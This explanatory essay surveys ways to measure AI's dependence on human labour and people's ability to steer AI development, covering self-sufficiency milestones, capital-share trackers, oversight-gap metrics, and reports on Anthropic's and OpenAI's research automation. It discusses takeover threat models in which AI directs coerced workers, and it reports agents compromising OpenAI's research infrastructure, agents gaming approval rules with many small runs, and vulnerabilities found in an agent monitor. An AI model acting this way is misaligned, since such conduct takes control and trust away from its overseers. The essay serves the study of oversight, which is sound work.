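*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI as self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with the chips, factories, power stations and robots available to them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wanted a milestone more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in too many ways. The milestone is also directly relevant to human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would be destroying themselves too.

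The test is very demanding. Cotra explains that AI systems would have to operate robots to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips just to keep running. They could make some extra copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but to make more they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, they would also need to replace materials that ran out and survive hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

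Even if AI had all the abilities needed to replace human labour, it could fail if those abilities were not yet in use when people died. For example, if people were still running the power stations, the grid might collapse before AI systems could build enough robots to take over. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work. Rapid automation seems more likely at software firms than at mines and electricity utilities, which have older equipment and stricter regulators. Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over slow parts of the supply chain.

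In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. An indicator of AI's need for people could be hardest to interpret during that period, when it matters most.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the path into stages, according to how much a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it. That figure has always been 100 per cent in every major sector. Farmers have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but it would produce nothing without people to operate it. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something without people, "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would,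 and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

Adequacy in AI production, which includes chips, chip plants and power stations, would be roughly the beginning of self-sufficiency. She expects AI research to pass these stages first. The loss of output from removing all the people gives no warning of adequacy, because it could stay at 100 per cent while the number of people AI production needs fell from ten million to one thousand.

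### Counting the people AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discuss an indicator that would change earlier, the number of people it takes to sustain the current AI population. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, work out this number, and track it over time. She guesses that it is in the tens of millions today, and Lee agrees with her guess.

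The count is difficult partly because AI production has no clear boundary. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. An engineer at a chip plant obviously counts, but it is less clear whether the farmer who feeds the engineer does. Researchers could settle this with a rule, such as including everyone whose absence would reduce the number of running AI systems within five years. They would have to use the same rule every year, because changing it could change the count by millions.

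Globaia's *AI Chain*, a public atlas of AI's physical supply chain, already maps 109 stages in 15 countries and 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. To produce the indicator, researchers would also need to know how many people work at each stage and estimate how many of them the stage could lose before it stopped.

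Counts of the human workforce behind AI would also need to allow for growth in AI itself. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the company's potential AI workforce at about 7 million in 2025. If the AI population grew tenfold while the human workforce behind it doubled, the number of people per AI system would fall by 80 per cent even as the total number of people rose. People's leverage depends on the total, but the ratio would give earlier evidence of automation.

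The number of people needed to keep an AI system running matters long before it reaches zero. Nobody could secretly force or persuade tens of millions of people in many countries to do this work. Once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A single government or company might be able to supply them. AI systems trying to take over would then no longer have to wait for robots that could do everything.

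Cotra's example of a weaker milestone is an AI population that depends on a thousand people doing unskilled work, with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which AI directs them. Lee thinks such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, because the work is spread across so many places. For example, a worker in Taiwan can't do a job that requires someone on site at a mine in Chile.

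The earpieces also change who can do the work, which affects leverage as much as the number of workers needed does. If AI production needs $N$ workers and $A$ people can do the work, it stops only when more than $A - N$ of them refuse. If it needs 20 million specialists and 25 million people have the skills, it stops when just over 5 million of them, a fifth, refuse. If it needs 20 million people and AI can direct any of a billion adults through the job, just over 98 per cent would have to refuse. The number of workers needed is the same in both cases, so researchers should also report how many people could do each job.

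### Why Lee expects it to take 50 years

Lee's median forecast is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His view comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough.

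His first worry about humanoid robots is their hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. One test is whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls with experience.

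Lee himself weakened this objection by accepting that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He also saw some scope for using more robots to make up for their lower quality.

Repair is a more serious obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Cotra and Lee discussed what would follow if output of good humanoid robots doubled every year, and Cotra put current output of humanoids at about 10,000 a year. At that rate of growth, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years, including 5 million in the tenth year. If they all still worked, that might be enough for the "millions of bodies" she thinks an AI civilisation would need. If each lasted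 only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any time that year.

Lee thinks going from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Annual doubling from 10,000 would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, so he and Cotra may not disagree much about how fast production could grow. They disagree more about whether today's humanoids are good enough for that growth to have begun.

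Lee also argues that chip production depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that AI may become so good at learning that it can work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee questions whether automation would make a plant much more productive, since the routine tasks are probably automated already. Cotra answers that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, so anything that helps to build new plants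 faster is valuable.

Finally, people may still be needed for the last 1 per cent of each job. Lee expects companies to buy specialised robots that do 95 to 99 per cent of a task, hire a person to load the parts or fix breakdowns, and then expand. If robots did 99 per cent of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the industry would need as many people as before. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the leftover tasks together, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and history at about the same time. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* goes further and argues that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, because building the machinery is relatively straightforward. Lee's delivery robots are a small counterexample, since they spread slowly even though their machinery was straightforward.

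Lee and Cotra would both watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots over the next few years, but they would interpret progress in specialised robots differently. If robotics advanced rapidly but factories made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role, whereas Cotra would want to know whether the number of people was shrinking anyway. Published figures should therefore separate humanoid robots from specialised ones.

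Nobody can use the output of robot factories to estimate progress on one possible route to AI running without human labour. Cotra thinks that AI much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks new technology of that kind could take decades.

### Following a dollar down the supply chain

*Tracking the economic singularity*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also calls the Transformation Tracker, uses an indirect measure of how much of a product still comes from human labour. The measure, called the network-adjusted private capital share, traces each dollar spent on a good through every supplier and calculates the share that ends up with the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. At 100 per cent, none of the money would pay for labour at any stage. The lab treats that as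 a full self-replication loop, in which machines make the machines that make the good.

Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist who works on the tracker, explained the idea in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* with an imaginary $5 cup of coffee. Of that, $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of things like beans, cups and electricity. Each supplier then divides its money among workers, owners and its own suppliers. The tracing never quite ends, but the amounts left to trace soon become tiny.

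Suppose an economy makes only robots and chips, and each industry buys from the other. Each dollar spent on their products divides as follows:

| Product | Paid for robots | Paid for chips | Paid to capital | Paid to labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chips | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Let $r$ be the network-adjusted capital share for robots and $c$ the share for chips. Capital gets 50 cents of each dollar spent on robots directly, plus its share of the 30 cents that go to the chipmaker. The same reasoning applies to chips, so

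$$r = 0.50 + 0.30c, \qquad c = 0.50 + 0.40r.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $r = 0.65 + 0.12r$, so $r = 0.65/0.88$, or about 74 per cent, and $c$ is about 80 per cent. The rest is labour, at 26 per cent for robots and 20 per cent for chips. These labour shares are higher than those in the makers' own accounts because making each product also requires labour in the other industry.

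With many industries, economists put the payments between them in a matrix $B$ and the direct capital shares in a list $\mathbf{a}$. The network-adjusted shares are then

$$\mathbf{k} = (I - B)^{-1}\mathbf{a},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Inverting the matrix does all the tracing at once. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the necessary input-output tables, which cover roughly 87 industries, according to Trammell.

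The calculation can reveal dependence on human labour that a visit to a factory would miss. Suppose the robot maker replaces all its workers with machines, so that capital directly gets 70 cents of each dollar, and the chipmaker changes nothing. The network-adjusted capital share for robots is then about 97 per cent, because people still help to make the chips. The loop closes only when labour's share is zero in both industries.

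If the loop did close, machines could multiply quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its capital in about a year, even with no other improvement in technology. That estimate assumes the full automation that Lee doubts, so it doesn't indicate when the loop might close, only that people could have little time to respond afterwards.

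### The latest readings

As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the network-adjusted share for electronics manufacturing as flat or slightly decreasing. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and below its peak earlier this millennium. In the interview, Trammell said that the split for semiconductors, which statisticians can calculate only every five years, has always been about 50-50.

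The lab rates both network-adjusted measures as "neutral evidence" of an economic transformation. To reach such a rating, it first converts the share $p$ to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which has no upper or lower limit, unlike a percentage. It then fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, with a model in which each deviation from the trend depends partly on earlier ones. Next it uses the model to simulate many possible histories, refits the trend to each, and simulates the years after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the measure only fluctuated around its 2010 level. This produces a range of values that would be unsurprising if nothing had changed.

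Finally, the lab compares the average of the past year's real data with this range. It counts a reading at or below the 20th percentile as "contradictory evidence", one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, one from the 80th to the 95th as "mild evidence" of transformation, and anything higher as "strong evidence". Even if nothing had changed and the model was right, about one reading in five would count as mild or strong evidence by chance. The neutral band is also wide, so a slow rise in automation could stay inside it for years.

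The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the economy-wide capital share as strong evidence because it has continued a long upward trend. The lab deliberately treats a persistent trend as evidence, but this one began well before modern AI, so the baseline matters. The flat reading for electronics is more relevant to self-sufficiency, and it gives no sign that machines are close to making electronics without people. These readings describe the United States, and Trammell noted that other countries, such as Japan, have more automation in many sectors and might provide earlier evidence of what is feasible.

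### Workers who cost little and matter a lot

Trammell said that if a good's network-adjusted capital share reached 100 per cent, everyone on earth could die and the good would still be made. That is a reasonable interpretation of exactly 100 per cent, but at 99 per cent people could still have substantial leverage. A technician who visits a chip plant once a month might account for a tiny part of its costs, yet the plant might stop without those visits.

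How much output depends on such workers is a matter of how easily capital can replace them, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard model of production where labour accounts for 1 per cent of costs, output relative to its normal level is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left(0.99 + 0.01\,\ell^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\ell$ is the fraction of workers who remain and the amount of capital stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, machines substitute easily for people, and losing every worker reduces output by only 2 per cent. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, losing every worker reduces output to zero. Yet the cost share before anyone leaves is 1 per cent in both cases, so the tracker would give the same reading.

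Even when machines are poor substitutes for workers, output can fall very little until most of the workers are gone. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, losing half the workers cuts output by about 1 per cent, and losing 99 per cent cuts it by about half. A short strike by a few people might therefore wrongly convince managers that they don't need any workers.

The economists Jones and Tonetti think machines are poor substitutes for people in the tasks that remain. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one, so the tasks not yet automated are "weak links" that hold back output even after most tasks have been automated. This supports Lee's argument about the last 1 per cent of each job. It also means that people could keep considerable leverage until very late, then lose it abruptly when machines take over the last essential tasks.

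Price changes can also move labour's share of costs without any automation. Profits count as income from capital, so if a chipmaker doubled the price of a 100-dollar chip that contained 10 dollars of its own workers' labour, labour's direct share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, even though the same people were doing the same work. Wage rises can hide automation, because labour's share would stay the same if a plant got rid of half its technicians and had to pay the rest twice as much. Regulators would need to know the number of workers as well as the cost share to detect either effect.

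### Robots, chip plants and data centres

Direct evidence about automation is patchy, but most of it suggests that AI production needs a great many people. Manufacturers now make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, far fewer than the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess, and Cotra says that today's humanoids are not very useful. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* compares today's growth in robot production with past surges in manufacturing, and examines which components would run out first. It mostly leaves out the possibility that robots will help build more robots, though Epoch AI expects this to become crucial eventually.

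Output figures would be more informative if manufacturers also reported how many hours their robots worked and how many hours people spent repairing them, because robots that mostly stand in laboratories do not reduce AI's need for human labour.

Chip plants are highly automated, but the industry is still looking for workers. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* cites an estimate by the SEMI Foundation, McKinsey and the National Science Foundation that the American industry could need nearly 189,000 more workers by the end of the decade, and that as many as 157,000 posts could go unfilled. The shortage includes technicians and quality specialists as well as engineers. It is evidence that chipmakers still need people, but it also gives them a strong reason to try to automate more of the work.

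Automating the plants would not be enough, because their suppliers also rely on human workers. TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and photolithography machines from a Dutch company, according to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025). Cotra has suggested studying how physically automated TSMC is today, which would provide a baseline for the most important part of the supply chain.

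Building data centres takes many people. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of labour, and each megawatt of new power generation about 6. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt data centre with its own new power supply would take about 11,000 person-years. Each megawatt of AI capacity also takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' time, so the data centre would need around 900 electricians for a year. Even in its lowest scenario, CSIS expects that by 2030 the United States will need about 63,000 more skilled workers than it would otherwise have.

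These construction figures show how much people could slow the growth of AI by refusing to work. To estimate how long existing AI systems could keep running without human labour, regulators would need maintenance figures, such as the hours of human repair work per megawatt each year. When Virginia's data centres switched to backup power in 2024, some stayed on it until someone reconnected them to the grid by hand, so even routine recovery from a grid fault could require a person on site.

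Operators could measure this dependence by keeping all staff out of one part of a data centre, forbidding remote repairs by people, and recording how long computing capacity took to fall below 90 per cent. Supervisors could end the test if there were a fire or a risk to customers. If capacity stayed above that level for 20 days in the first year and 200 days five years later, that would be a clear sign that maintenance staff were losing leverage, even if they still had their jobs and their wages still made up the same share of the data centre's costs.

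## Are people still steering the development of AI?

AI research may stop needing people sooner than power stations or chip plants do, so AI companies could be among the first places where people lose the option to regain control. These companies already use their AI systems to help build the next ones. Suppose a model that writes training code makes a subtle mistake that leaves its successor less likely to report problems. The company then uses that successor to check the code for the model after it. By the time anyone notices the mistake, correcting it could mean going back several models and redoing work that nobody on the staff fully understands.

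Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and might never do so. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement because research on getting models to follow human intentions may not keep pace with research on making them more capable.

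### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control its outputs, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They care most about the oversight gap, the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. They also distinguish the oversight achieved from the capacity for it. A company with plenty of expert reviewers has the capacity, but achieves little oversight if it lets them skip reviews to meet a deadline.

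Automation can increase the need for oversight, because agents produce more code and experiments than people do and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. It can also reduce how much oversight people provide, because companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

Suppose a company's agents produce 400 code changes a day, and each needs half an hour of human review. The company's 100 researchers each spend two hours a day reviewing, which provides the 200 hours needed. A year later, the agents produce 2,000 changes a day. The researchers now write little code themselves, so each spends five hours a day on review. Total review time has risen from 200 hours to 500, but the company needs 1,000, so the oversight gap has grown from zero to 500 hours a day.

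The 14 metrics cover different parts of the problem:

| Metric | What it helps to measure | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tasks | Automation, pace of progress | High |
| 2. AI alone compared with people alone and mixed teams | Automation, pace of progress, oversight needed | Moderate |
| 3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch in tests | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate |
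| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight needed | High |
| 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Automation, pace of progress | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff views on how much AI speeds up their work | Automation, pace of progress, oversight capacity | High |
| 7. Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Automation, oversight needed and achieved | Low to moderate |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Automation, oversight achieved | Moderate |
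| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight needed and achieved | Low to moderate |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight needed | Low to moderate |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Automation, pace of progress, oversight capacity and achieved | Moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Automation | Moderate to high |
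| 13. Capital share of research spending | Automation | High |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Automation, oversight needed | Moderate to high |

Most of the metrics that are easier to collect measure how much of the work AI does. Only the ninth metric measures the oversight gap directly, and it is one of the hardest to collect.

### Measuring who decides, who checks and what slips through

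The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring who is steering AI development. Staff would fill it in whenever the company approved a major step, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. They would record whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, flagged a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The question about options is particularly useful because a manager choosing between AI-generated proposals may not think of alternatives the AI left out.

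Companies would first have to define which decisions count as high-stakes. The answers would also be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

Time-tracking software could show how much checking people do. It would classify the activity on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output, and the company would report the average share of time spent on each. Staff may object on privacy grounds, and the software cannot distinguish careful reading from scrolling. Total review time can also be misleading. In the example above, it rose by 150 per cent while the average time per change fell from 30 minutes to 15. Companies should therefore report review time alongside the amount of work that needs reviewing.

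To measure defects, a company would take random samples of AI-generated code, data analyses and training logs. For each item, it would record what kind of review the work received, which defects people found, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before the work went into use. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Much work is partly human and partly AI-generated, so companies may need to label which parts came from AI.

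The number of defects that reviewers catch can fall while the number that escape rises. Suppose agents introduce 50 defects in 1,000 code changes and reviewers catch 40, so 10 escape. A year later the agents introduce only 30, but the reviewers have become careless and catch 12, so 18 escape. The drop from 40 to 12 might look like an improvement in the agents' work, and the company won't know about the 18 escaped defects until they cause trouble or someone checks the work again.

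Permission lists are easier to compile, because companies that use agents already have to decide what the agents may do. A list would specify, for example, whether an agent can change production code, start a training run or deploy a model without human approval. Chan and colleagues point out that practice may differ from the list, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Rules can also have loopholes. Agents that need approval only for large experiments could run a hundred small ones instead. A company might also reasonably give more freedom to a system that had proved more reliable than its staff.

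The capital share needs only ordinary accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100.$$

If a company spends 2 billion dollars on computing for research and 1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 67 per cent. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people but, like a product's capital share, it can also rise without automation. Doubling the computing budget to pay for a larger training run would raise it to 80 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the share with the breakdown of computing power, which would show whether the extra money went on training or on running agents.

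### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

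The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because earlier figures understated Anthropic's performance or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

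METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. But METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen signs that it might soon.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence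 is missing.

Faster AI development leaves less time for oversight. If Anthropic used to release a major model every 12 months and needed three months to study each one properly, it had nine months to act on what it learned. If it released models twice as often, it would have three months. But a benchmark index doesn't show whether people are using that time well. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have been better evidence of whether people are steering development. Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

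In May, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Staff surveys are among the easiest of the 14 metrics to collect, so companies may be tempted to rely on them too much.

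In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

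Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In the version Chan and colleagues quote, this meant two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has since made its thresholds more detailed. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such an acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. Days earlier, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra had written that METR's report seemed to show that Anthropic had already crossed it.

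Including expected progress makes the threshold a leading indicator, so a company can tighten its safeguards before the acceleration arrives. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than an observation, especially when the company has redacted the details. Meeting the threshold also shows only that research is speeding up, and people might still be steering it well.

### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

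OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, released on 6 September 2026, that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the combined working time, up from less than half before June.

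This figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, and that the total includes parallel agents and their subagents. A researcher who ran ten agents on the same problem and used only the best answer would raise the figure without getting ten times as much done.

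OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the text its agents produce, which offers some support for the claim. But planning doesn't take many words. An agent could write a one-page proposal that determined a month of experiments, then produce thousands of pages of code to carry them out. The survey of high-stakes decisions would be a much better test of the claim.

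Agents also still need help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by November, agents could complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. Fewer interventions could mean that agents have improved or that people have stopped watching closely.

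The best evidence that people at OpenAI were still steering is that they stopped some of the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then put a two-week pause on one kind of training for its latest models intended for deployment. This tested in practice whether the company could stop work, but only after the agents had done something serious.

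Research can be hard to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers found other uses for the machines, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. People could still redirect the research, but the change would have been hard to see from total computing power alone.

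### Does automation make oversight easier?

Automated research could be easier to oversee than human research because agents leave detailed logs of what they did and often of their reasoning. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which few human employees would accept. Chan and colleagues add that automating routine work could free researchers for oversight, and that AI tools might eventually catch errors more cheaply or reliably than people can.

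Logs are only useful, however, if someone reads them. At OpenAI's August ratio, a researcher would need more than three days to follow each day of the agents' work at the speed they did it. AI systems will therefore have to do much of the checking. In the earlier example, 2,000 daily changes needed 1,000 hours of review, and the researchers had 500. If AI reviewers could safely clear 1,200 routine changes, the remaining 800 would need 400 hours, which the researchers could cover. But if the AI reviewers had the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the code, they could miss the agents' mistakes, and the review would only appear adequate.

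Companies can investigate this by telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often their oversight catches it. In a related exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.

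It is also unclear how much of the time that automation saves goes into oversight. Chan and colleagues note that companies might spend it on making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This suggests that some of the saved time went into more research, but the company's computing power had also grown, so it doesn't prove that researchers were neglecting oversight. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, includes data on how researchers divide their time. If companies published such data regularly, outsiders could see whether oversight was keeping up.

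### Telling lost steering from automated work

The table compares two hypothetical AI companies that automate their research equally fast. The second column shows the readings both start with, and the last two columns show each company's readings two years later.

| Reading | Start | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Capital share of research spending | 67% | 90% | 90% |
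| Major decisions in which staff adopted AI's recommendation unchanged | 20% | 30% | 85% |
| Deliberate sabotage caught in tests | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Escaped defects per 1,000 AI-written changes | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| Agents may start large training runs without approval | No | No | Yes |

The first two readings are the same for both companies, but only Company B is losing the ability to steer. None of its other readings would prove this alone. Staff might adopt most of the AI's recommendations because they are good, and the company might have given the agents their permissions because they proved reliable. The readings are worrying together because AI has gained influence over important decisions while the company has become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Chan and colleagues also see a significant concern if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work rise together.

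The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly resemble the first two rows. OpenAI's pause in July and METR's finding that AI could not yet do the most important training work alone suggest that people were still steering in late 2026. But if a company started to resemble Company B, the kind of data now public would probably not reveal it.

Steering could also change a lot while the totals barely change. AI research may have weak links like those Jones and Tonetti describe, and Chan and colleagues give the example of setting the research's overall direction. If AI took over that task last, measures of automation would hardly move, because the task takes few hours. But choosing the direction is a large part of steering, so a company should pay more attention to who makes those choices than to how long they take.

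Even Company A might be unable to continue its research safely if it had to switch off its agents. None of the 14 metrics directly measures this, but the second could be adapted, because it includes teams of people working without AI. A company could give such a team a failed training run every year and time how long it took to find the fault. Chan and colleagues caution that results from different people are hard to compare over time, so the company would need to test many researchers. If most of them took two days in the first year and could not find the fault in the third, the company would know that its staff could no longer correct a model without another model's help.

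## How many consequential decisions does AI make without meaningful human review?

Like AI companies, benefits offices, insurers, lenders and armies hand decisions to AI, usually with a person who can overrule the system. If that person approves whatever the system proposes, nobody is likely to notice when it goes wrong, and people must notice a problem before they can regain control. A natural indicator is the delegated-decision share, the proportion of consequential decisions that AI makes without meaningful human review. Apparently no government has calculated it, partly because people disagree about almost every term in that definition.

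### Building the fraction

Take all the consequential decisions in one field, such as welfare benefits, and give each decision $i$ a weight $w_i$ for how much it matters. Let $a_i$ be 1 if AI made the decision, or gave advice that amounted to it, and 0 otherwise. Let $m_i$ be 1 if a person meaningfully reviewed it, and 0 otherwise. The delegated-decision share is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i\,(1-m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

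The denominator includes decisions that people make without AI. If it excluded them, an agency that used AI for only ten cases and reviewed none would score 100 per cent.

It isn't obvious what counts as one decision. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes how the UK used an algorithm in 2020 to estimate grades for students who could not sit their exams because of Covid, and how it unfairly favoured private school students. Officials made one decision to adopt the algorithm, but it affected every student's grade. The simplest rule is to count one decision for each person whose case the AI settles. The choice to adopt the algorithm should count separately, with a weight that reflects everyone it affects. AI agents need a different rule, because one task can involve hundreds of steps, most of which only read files. It makes more sense to count the steps that commit someone to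 something, such as sending a payment or deleting a database.

A consequential decision seriously affects people's rights, safety, livelihood or security, or the course of an institution. Official definitions are often broader. Canada's federal rules cover any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That would probably include decisions on fishing permits as well as asylum claims, so a measure using this definition would depend heavily on how much weight it gave each type of decision.

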